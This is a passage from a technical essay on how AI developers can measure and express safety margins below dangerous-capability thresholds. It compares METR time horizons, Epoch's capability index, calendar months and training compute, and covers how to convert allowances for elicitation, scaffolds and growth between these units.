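The first row is the strangest because the model is credited with more successes but has a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there strongly affect the fit and make the curve shallower. With no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve reaches 50% later. An evaluator whose prompt eliminated the careless failures would therefore record an elicitation gain of minus 0.4 doublings.

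When each model has its own slope, an extra success can lower its estimated horizon. Fixing one slope for all models prevents this. METR found that a common slope also predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method it tried, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it outperforms separate slopes on nearly every measure. A common slope is therefore the better choice for calculating a margin.

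Human task times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

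If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too long by the same 1.2 doublings, and the error cancels when a developer calculates an allowance by subtracting one model's horizon from another's. The error doesn't cancel when the developer compares a horizon with a threshold based on how long a real attack would take.

### Lewis's objection

Lewis thinks a time horizon is little more than a test score converted to an exponential scale. METR gives every model the same suite, so the share of tasks a model completes nearly determines its horizon. In Lewis's plot of the two, the horizon doubled with about every 6 percentage points of score. Steady progress of 6 points a year would therefore appear as a horizon that doubles every year. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, likewise suggests that horizons may add little to plain accuracy. It also notes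 that the original data contained only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025.

If METR fixes the length of every task and uses the same slope, β, for every model, two models with the same weighted score on the same tasks must get the same horizon. The common-slope method, which works best for margins, therefore also most fully confirms this part of Lewis's argument.

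Lewis's example uses METR's corrected horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the update would have added 426 minutes, more than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd, which seems right. The same update is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 points of test score by Lewis's rule.

The example rules out margins in hours but is a much weaker objection to margins in doublings. Lewis suggests taking the logarithm, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this, as does the scatter in METR's human times. On this view, the exponential curve describes how people slow down on hard tasks, and AI ability may be rising almost linearly.

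Lewis thinks even doublings of the horizon may not be equal. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single small actions, and most of the others are longer projects that need many such actions in a row. As with the ten-step attack, a small improvement on each action greatly raises the chance of finishing a long task. Longer tasks would then separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, and horizons would appear to grow faster as models moved past the short tasks. Lewis notes that the trend does bend upward at about that point, in 2024. Lewis doesn't prove that the tasks caused the bend, which could equally have come from better models. A developer should still hesitate to combine growth rates from before and after it.

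### Human time as an anchor

The best reply to Lewis is that the link between human time and AI success didn't have to exist. METR timed people, tested models, and found that success falls fairly regularly as the logarithm of task length rises. Lewis accepts this as an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring. Researchers estimate how hard each task is for AI, relate that difficulty to something measurable outside the test, and state ability in that outside unit. Educators have long done something similar with the Lexile Framework for reading.

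Indices aren't anchored to human task time. Epoch's index can therefore combine dozens of benchmarks without timing people on any question, but a threshold of 175 has no meaning apart from the models and tests behind it. With horizons, evaluators can add a harder task by timing people on it, without needing older models that get intermediate scores on both the old and new tests. Biologists and security experts can also judge whether a model that does a week of skilled work is alarming without knowing item response theory.

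However, human task time has to track AI success in the field where the danger lies. METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, and whether the model succeeded. Where the correlation is weak, a model can become much more capable without a clear change in its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian propose checking the correlation by plotting each task's human time against its difficulty for AI. A developer could do this for its own dangerous-capability tests before stating a margin in doublings.

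Measured task length also depends on whom the evaluators time. METR's contractors, like new hires, have not worked on the system before. On maintenance tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors, so a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take one of those engineers about 1.6 hours. The difference is 3.3 doublings, more than the whole margin of the developer with the 2-hour model.

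## Calendar time

A developer that needs nine months to secure its models against theft wants to know whether one of them will reach the threshold sooner than that. To find out, it divides the capability gap by the rate of progress:

months left = 12 × (T − C) / r.

The time left before capability reaches a threshold is (T − C)/r years, where T is the threshold, C is the model's measured capability, and r is the yearly gain in capability, all in the same unit. With a threshold of 180 index points, a model at 170 and a gain of 20 points a year, the developer has six months. The formula also works for time horizons. If horizons double every 131 days, a margin of three doublings lasts about 13 months.

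Durations, unlike dates, are on a ratio scale, but twelve months bring twice the capability gain of six only if r is constant. A margin in months combines a distance in some other unit with an assumption about r, and a reader can't recover either from the months alone.

Dividing the gap by the rate gives a result that doesn't depend on the size of an index point. If Epoch made its points half as large, the gap and the rate would both double and the answer would still be six months. Two companies with different indices can therefore compare their margins in months, though not in points, if their scales differ only by a constant factor. If the size of a point changes somewhere above today's best models, the developer is applying an r measured in points of one size to points of another size.

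### Why developers use months anyway

Much of the work around a threshold is tied to dates. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside review takes more time. In its May review, METR (2026) criticized the February report for, among other things, overlooking a possible substantial acceleration in AI research. The next report, in August, covered models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, almost four months after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. A growth allowance has to cover delays like this one, which are already measured in months.

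Deadlines are also easy to enforce. When Anthropic promised in 2024 to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since its last full assessment, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that it should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months. Outsiders could check that commitment, whereas only Anthropic knows when its effective compute has quadrupled. Board members can also act on an estimate of "about four months" without knowing item response theory.

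The recent proposals for pacing AI development do not use dates. Pachocki's limits, as Kaplan describes them, would bind a company until it reached a safety milestone, however long that took. The company would still want to know how many months it had before it hit the limit, so it could start the necessary research in time.

### The same gap at different rates

Epoch AI tested whether progress on its index had sped up by fitting two joined straight lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best when joined at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration, although the slopes give 85%.

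A later Epoch AI analysis, with data from September 2026, put the rate for reasoning models at 14 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread about METR's November findings, gives the recent trend on Anthropic's own index as 29 points a year. METR estimated that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. The table applies each rate to a gap of 10 points.

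| Index and period | Points a year | Months to close 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's, before April 2024 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| Epoch's, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| Epoch's, record-setting reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's, before October 2025 | about 15 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic's, since October 2025 | 29 | 4.1 |

The two indices have points of different sizes, so only rows for the same index are comparable. On Epoch's index, a developer 10 points below its threshold lost more than six months of margin when growth sped up in April 2024, though neither its model nor the threshold had changed. A fixed six-month interval between assessments allowed for about 4 points of growth at the old rate and nearly 8 at the new one.

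The developer would also have learned of the change late. Epoch found the break in data that run 20 months past it, and METR published its estimate 13 months after the acceleration it describes. Until then, a developer using the old rate would have thought it had nearly twice as much time as it did.

### How well anyone knows the rate

Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the rate after the break is 13 to 18 points a year, so a 10-point gap would last 6.7 to 9.2 months.

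Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves by how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was usually one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where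 a program can check the answer, so a developer with a threshold for help with biological weapons has little reason to assume that the same rate applies.

The higher starting point of the reasoning line is a problem for any margin measured in months, because the formula assumes continuous progress, while capability jumps when new models are released. On Epoch's September trend, the record should have been about 168 when Fable 5.2 came out in November. The model scored 174, which the trend would not have reached for another five months. Bogaart and colleagues also noted that it was above the earlier trend. Part of the difference may come from refitting, which had raised other recent scores by 2 or 3 points. Even so, a developer with a three-month margin could have lost all of it in one release.

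The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the numbers. The 1.9x estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, and other defensible analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that neither 1.3x nor 3x would be surprising.

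Outsiders can't narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment for the number that converts Anthropic's margin into months.

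A similar gap appeared in August, when Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical effect on a margin in months, and it mattered here only because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rate.

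A gap from December shows how wide the range is. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic has an internal model at 186.3 on its own index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, is at 179.4. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap is just under three months of progress. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year and the speed-up was between 1.1x and 2.9x, the gap is about two to five months.

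### What caused the changes

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, some put AI's speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these polls little weight.

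In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the twelvefold figure more seriously. Capability growth depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute isn't growing faster, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If better models then speed up research further, the acceleration compounds.

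The LessWrong user nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the data, and argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about 2x, at different times. OpenAI's came in 2024 and put the company so far ahead that its record became almost identical to the industry's, so the break in Epoch's index is mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and is visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data. If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the record should now be rising about four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's may be the same effect, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later.

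This reading would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers, since OpenAI had already sped up during the earlier period. METR itself lists an unusually slow historical rate at Anthropic as one way its figure could be too high. But the reading requires assuming that Anthropic didn't substantially expand this kind of training until some time after it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. METR had also seen internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, though its reasons aren't public.

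dprkay takes an intermediate position, expecting that the large Mythos models brought a jump, followed by a moderate acceleration from using them internally. He finds that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the chart quite well, while a jump alone does not. Mowshowitz thinks someone could have defended that story from public models, but not after METR added the internal ones, which raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. That may help explain why Anthropic is moving faster, but steady growth in spending does not explain a change of pace in October 2025.

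For a margin, the dispute is about whether r will keep rising. If reinforcement learning caused a single change of slope, the new rate should hold roughly steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI research is feeding on itself, r grows while the developer waits. Suppose r doubles every year from its present value. The time left, in years, is then

log₂(1 + 0.69 × G / r),

where G is the gap and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A margin that would last 24 months at a constant rate lasts only 15. A six-month margin still lasts just over five. So the cause matters a great deal for forecasts a year or more ahead, and much less for getting safely to the next assessment, where the uncertainty about the present rate is the bigger problem.

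### The other allowances as months of progress

Elicitation, enhancement and noise do not happen over time, so a developer can express them in months only as the time ordinary progress would take to produce an equal gain. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it also released GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer and scored 3 points higher on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, that enhancement equals 2.6 months of progress. A developer who forgot to switch on reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would understate its score by 3 points too, and would need an elicitation allowance of the same length.

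An elicitation allowance of 2.6 months covers hidden ability that the model already has. A user may find the right prompt on the first day, so the 2.6 months is not how long the ability will take to appear.

Noise is the oddest of the three to express in calendar time. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extends about 3.2 points above its score, which equals 4.6 months of progress at Epoch's pre-April 2024 rate but 2.5 months at its later rate. The conversion makes the test look almost twice as precise, although only the rate of progress has changed.

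All three conversions divide by r, so an error in r changes them and the gap itself in the same proportion, and these allowances still take up the same share of the margin. The growth allowance stays at six months, the time until the next assessment, whatever the value of r. If the gap is 12 points, with 3 points set aside for elicitation and 3 for enhancement, 6 points remain. At 8.3 points a year, they last about 8.7 months, comfortably longer than the interval between assessments. At 15.5 points a year, they last about 4.6 months, and the model could cross the threshold before anyone tests it again.

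The developer also has to choose whose progress r describes, and on what kind of work. Growth depends on how fast the developer's own models improve, and nostalgebraist's comparison shows that one company's rate can differ from the industry's for a year or more. If Naam is right that ability on real research tasks at OpenAI has grown more slowly than index scores imply, a rate taken from an index would understate the time left before a research threshold. Allowances converted at different rates can't be meaningfully added, even though all of them are in months.

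## Converting one unit into another

Whichever unit a developer picks for its margin, some allowances will be in a different one. To convert them, the developer needs a conversion function, a formula fitted to measurements of models that researchers have tested in both units. The researchers plot one measurement against the other, fit a line to the points, and check the line on models they left out of the fit.

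### From capability to time horizon

Ho and colleagues did this in the Rosetta Stone paper behind Epoch's index. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give every model a capability, C, on a raw scale whose zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. GPT-5 comes out at 2.65. They then took the models whose time horizons METR had measured, fitted a straight line from C to the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them, and checked it on the other 40%. The fit had an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in log horizons. With the horizon in minutes, the formula is

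horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, the formula gives 181 minutes, or about three hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula's estimate for that model is 0.4 doublings too high.

One more unit of C multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Doubling the horizon therefore takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the raw scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 index points. This is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling.

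Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well than the whole index. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², which means that guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is odd, because METR's tasks are also largely programming, and it suggests that a similar subject isn't enough reason to convert a gain on one benchmark into a gain in horizon.

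The formula also turns a rate of progress into a doubling time. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 a year and doubles it every 4.1 months. The confidence interval corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months. Ho and colleagues give about 4 months in a footnote and about 5 in the main text. METR's figure was seven months for 2019 to early 2025. For the period since 2023, it was 5.4 months on the old task suite and 4.3 on the new one.

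The seven-month figure includes the slower years before 2024, so a fairer comparison splits the data. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The formula converts those rates to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, slightly shorter than the 7 and 4 months that Ho and colleagues quote from METR's original study.

METR's new suite, however, lengthened GPT-5's horizon and shortened those of two GPT-4 versions. If those changes are typical, the slope rises from 3.69 to between 4.5 and 4.9, and a doubling takes about 0.15 units. An allowance of one index point would then convert to about a quarter more doublings, even though no model changed.

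### From training compute to capability

The same paper relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Bigger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so a line fitted through all models would attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k separately within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because models in the same family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.12 units.

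Chaining the two formulas gives a rough exchange rate between all the units except loss.

| Unit | Equivalent of one doubling of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Raw capability | 0.19 units |
| Epoch's index | 4.5 to 5 points |
| Training compute, same algorithms | 3.1x (2.6x to 4.8x, depending on the family) |
| Calendar time, at 0.55 units a year | 4.1 months |

The compute row is the weakest. The estimates of k for the families were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last one but had no strong reason to drop it.

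The estimate of algorithmic progress comes from b, which rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so each year a developer needs about a sixth of the compute for the same capability. The range across families is 1x to 50x, and much of its width comes from the conversion. In units of capability, the estimates for the three families agree tolerably well, at 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40 a year. As compute multiples, the same results are 4x, 5x and 20x. A developer whose margin is in index points should therefore keep algorithmic progress in capability units and not convert it into a compute multiple.

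### Predicting human time from AI results

Measuring time horizons requires timing people on tasks, which is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to estimate these times instead. It fitted an item response model to individual tasks from five sources: METR's suite, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (hacking challenges). The item response model infers each task's difficulty from which AI models solve it.

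METR's 170 tasks already had human times, so they served to calibrate difficulty against time. A straight line fits the logarithm of human time against difficulty with an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. An evaluator can use that line to estimate how long people would need for a task nobody has timed. The line also gives a model's horizon, which is the human time for a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

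On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were within one doubling of the first team's time in competition records, meaning between half and twice that time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated the times from task descriptions. But the R² on Cybench was only 0.45, and Liu and colleagues tested only challenges that at least one model had solved, because the method can't reliably place tasks that every model fails, which are the ones a developer approaching a cyber threshold would most like to time.

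BRIDGE puts the doubling time at about six months, so the growth allowance for a six-month interval between assessments is one doubling, compared with one and a half under the Rosetta Stone formula. The two methods also rank individual models differently. Epoch's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at the time, while BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it.

Liu and colleagues' result is less independent as support for METR's trend than they consider it, because METR's tasks fix the time scale and the argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The straight line also doesn't reflect Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder.

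### How conversion error enters a margin

Suppose an allowance is a in one unit and the slope of the conversion is m, so that it becomes m × a in the other. If a and m have independent errors s_a and s_m, the converted allowance has an error of about

√(m² × s_a² + a² × s_m²).

The second term grows with the allowance. Depending on the LLaMA family, one doubling of the horizon requires 2.6x to 4.8x the compute, while a margin of three doublings requires 17x to 109x.

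An error in the slope also affects every allowance converted with it, in the same direction. Say a developer converts two allowances of 6 index points at 5 points per doubling, and the slope may be off by 20%. Each allowance comes to 1.2 doublings, with an error of 0.24. Because both errors come from the same slope, they add directly, and the error on the sum is 0.48. The square-root rule would give 0.34, which is too small.

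Errors in the intercept (the −4.58 in Epoch's formula), like systematic errors in METR's human task times, cancel when a developer converts a difference between two models, but not when the developer compares a converted level with a threshold. So it is safer to convert an allowance than a level.

Converting a margin to another unit and back also shrinks it if each direction uses a separately fitted line. A line fitted to predict horizons from capability is not the inverse of one fitted to predict capability from horizons. With an R² of 0.85, a margin of three doublings converted with one line and back with the other becomes 2.55 doublings. Using one line and its inverse avoids this loss.

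METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a slope for benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, as most do. That percentage can't determine both a model's horizon and how steeply its success falls with task length. METR used the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6. On an imaginary test made up entirely of 4-hour tasks, a score of 20% would then mean a horizon of 48 minutes. If the true slope were 0.4, it would mean 22 minutes. At a score of 50%, the assumption doesn't affect the result, since both slopes give 4 hours.

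The same thing happens to any conversion that extrapolates beyond its data, and developers with strong models have to extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and its successors only include tasks of up to about 30 hours. When Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028, they got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval is 3.5 doublings wide, and it assumes the trend line stays straight.

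*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, converts ECI scores into time horizons. The consultant read the scores off a chart in one of Anthropic's system cards and found that they predicted log horizons with an R² above 0.99. For Claude Mythos Preview, the fitted line gave a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

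Anthropic then released Opus 4.8 and reported scores based on 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and all the values shifted a little. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant refitted the line, and the estimate for Mythos Preview fell by a quarter of a doubling, to 33.8 hours. This shift could not have been foreseen from the R² of 0.99, because R² measures only how well the line fits one set of scores.

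METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It could establish only that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours, but it measured the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, 0.8 doublings below the original prediction. The consultant replied that the prediction was for the launch version, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on cyber tests. That defense is fair, but it leaves the conversion untested where a developer would have needed it.

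### When loss and the indices parted

Using a conversion also means assuming that the two units will keep moving together. That assumption may have failed mildly in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April, while progress on METR's horizon sped up by only 40%, in October. If the logarithm of the horizon were a fixed straight-line function of the index, both would have sped up by the same percentage on the same day. The mismatch could well be noise, because Ho and colleagues' detection method detected an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on synthetic data that had none.

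The mismatch with pretraining loss is much larger. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, so any function of loss alone gives them nearly the same capability, although almost three years of progress separate them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast from February 2026 as it had before. With a fixed conversion from loss to index points, an index that had been rising by 14 points a year would have begun to rise by about 100 points a year. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's MCI shows a break at that time.

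METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both reflect this second ability. The balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

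If the METR researchers are right, an index score is roughly the sum of a model's prediction ability and its use of tokens, and loss tracks only prediction. OpenAI would have made most of its gains in the use of tokens until 2025 and in prediction since then, while the total rose at about the same pace. The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Evaluators could test it by rescoring all the models with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the break of February 2026 should appear in those scores.

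Adding the release date as a second variable can partly correct the conversion from loss to index points. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* predicted the Epoch scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from the base model's perplexity and the release date, with an R² of 0.90. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). A conversion that was right in January would therefore be about 3.5 points too low by July, an error equivalent to most of a doubling of the horizon.

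The release date is a proxy for everything developers learn to do after pretraining, so the repair works only as long as they keep learning at the same speed. Kaplan notes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its pretraining. That helps in setting a growth allowance when the next model will get much the same post-training as the last one. Relying on loss would have misled anyone at OpenAI in 2024, when the post-training changed.

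Converting loss into a particular dangerous ability is even harder. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve.

### Converting the gain from a scaffold

All the conversions from capability or loss to another unit come from comparing different models. Successive frontier models tend to improve at everything together, because each is trained with more compute, better data and more practice than the last. The next model will probably differ from the present one in the same ways, so the conversions are suitable for a growth allowance.

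A scaffold changes what a model can do without changing the model itself. It may therefore raise the index without raising the horizon, just as thick-soled shoes would make a child taller without improving their reading, even though taller schoolchildren read better on average because they are older. For example, if a search tool adds 5 index points, all from tests of factual knowledge, the conversion predicts that the horizon will double. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so the tool might not help with them at all.

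The opposite error, setting aside too little, is more dangerous. A scaffold that lets a model keep notes through a long job could double its horizon but add only 1 point to an index built largely from short questions. A developer that converted that point into doublings would set aside a fifth of a doubling for an enhancement that produced a full doubling.

The Rosetta Stone data can't reveal either error, because Ho and colleagues deliberately left out results from special scaffolds. They had good reasons, since few scaffolds have results on several benchmarks and a model tuned for one test would get an unrepresentative score. But leaving them out means nobody has checked the line on the kind of change that an enhancement allowance covers.

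Compute-equivalent gain partly avoids this problem, because k is estimated within model families. On this measure, 5 index points correspond to 3.5 times the training compute, with a range of 2.9 to 5.8 times across the three families. However, the model with the scaffold won't necessarily do as well on a hacking task as a model with that extra training.

To fit a conversion for scaffolds, evaluators would have to run several models with and without several scaffolds, on both the index's benchmarks and timed tasks, and plot the change in benchmark results against the change in timed-task results. BRIDGE could be adapted for this, because Liu and colleagues included public SWE-bench results for different combinations of model and agent software, and each combination can have its own ability score. Those results cover only one benchmark, though, and a scaffold that makes a few kinds of task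 much easier will not fit a single score well.

For one model and one scaffold, a developer can skip the conversion and run the timed tasks twice. If the time horizon doubles between the two runs and the index gains 1 point, the allowance for a threshold set in hours is one doubling.

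## Adding the four allowances in one worked case

Running the timed tasks with and without a scaffold shows how much that scaffold adds to one model. A margin also has to cover untried scaffolds and models that haven't been trained yet, so the developer adds up allowances that researchers estimated separately. The total is right only if each gain stays the same when combined with the others, and few experiments have tested this.

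### What post-training and scaffolds added in tests

In March 2024 METR tried to find out how large a safety margin should be to cover improvements made to a model after testing, whether by the developer or by someone who had stolen it. It built agents from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, including coding, system administration and estimation puzzles, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. With the simplest scaffold, which could only run Bash and Python commands, the raw pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, completed 30%.

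METR then worked on improving the agent for that version. It added tools for browsing, vision and file editing, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but with an error of 6 points either way on both the old and new rates, the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as many points as METR's scaffolding. In log-odds it had added nearly six times as much (2.1 against 0.36), because post-training started from a success rate near zero.

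METR took this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it well to act as an agent. The models are now very old, and METR listed reasons why its numbers might be too high or too low. For example, it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. METR also tried its best scaffold on the finished GPT-4 but not on the raw one, so the results don't show whether the gains are additive. It did run several scaffolds on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it had developed them mostly for GPT-4, so any smaller gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo could be because the scaffolds weren't tuned for that model.

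Two years later METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (recalculations with randomly redrawn data), and Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant, and quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. METR suggests that the commercial scaffolds suit work in which a person checks in, since GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help when no user was present.

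These results don't help anyone choose a unit, because a gain of zero is zero in all of them. A more useful footnote reports that, in preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If that holds up, switching from ReAct to Triframe lengthens GPT-5's horizon and shortens Opus 4.5's, and this interaction remains in every unit.

### Whether stronger models gain more

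*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from more computation during use, and systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and specialized fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software vulnerabilities. Because the developer can't measure asset gain, any enhancement allowance it sets will omit it.

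Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to add less as models become more competent, but think that complex systems of cooperating agents can add more. Their example is the elaborate scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. They also point out that extra inference compute did little for early models and became effective only after reinforcement learning. In that case growth made an enhancement possible, and an evaluator who had tested it on the older model would have measured almost no gain. The gains also reinforce one another. A hacking agent uses its scaffold to recognize vulnerabilities and its inference compute to search many databases and try many attacks. These claims are plausible, but the paper contains no experiments measuring the size of the effects.

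Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had raised the same problem in the review that introduced compute-equivalent gain. They noted that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps bigger models more, but they didn't attempt to quantify such effects. They also reproduced results for a small version of the coding model AlphaCode. Its developers added six enhancements one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The fourth enhancement added 3.8 points, while the last, which groups similar candidate programs before choosing which to submit, lowered the rate by 0.2 points. Grouping might have helped if it had been added first, but the developers reported only one order.

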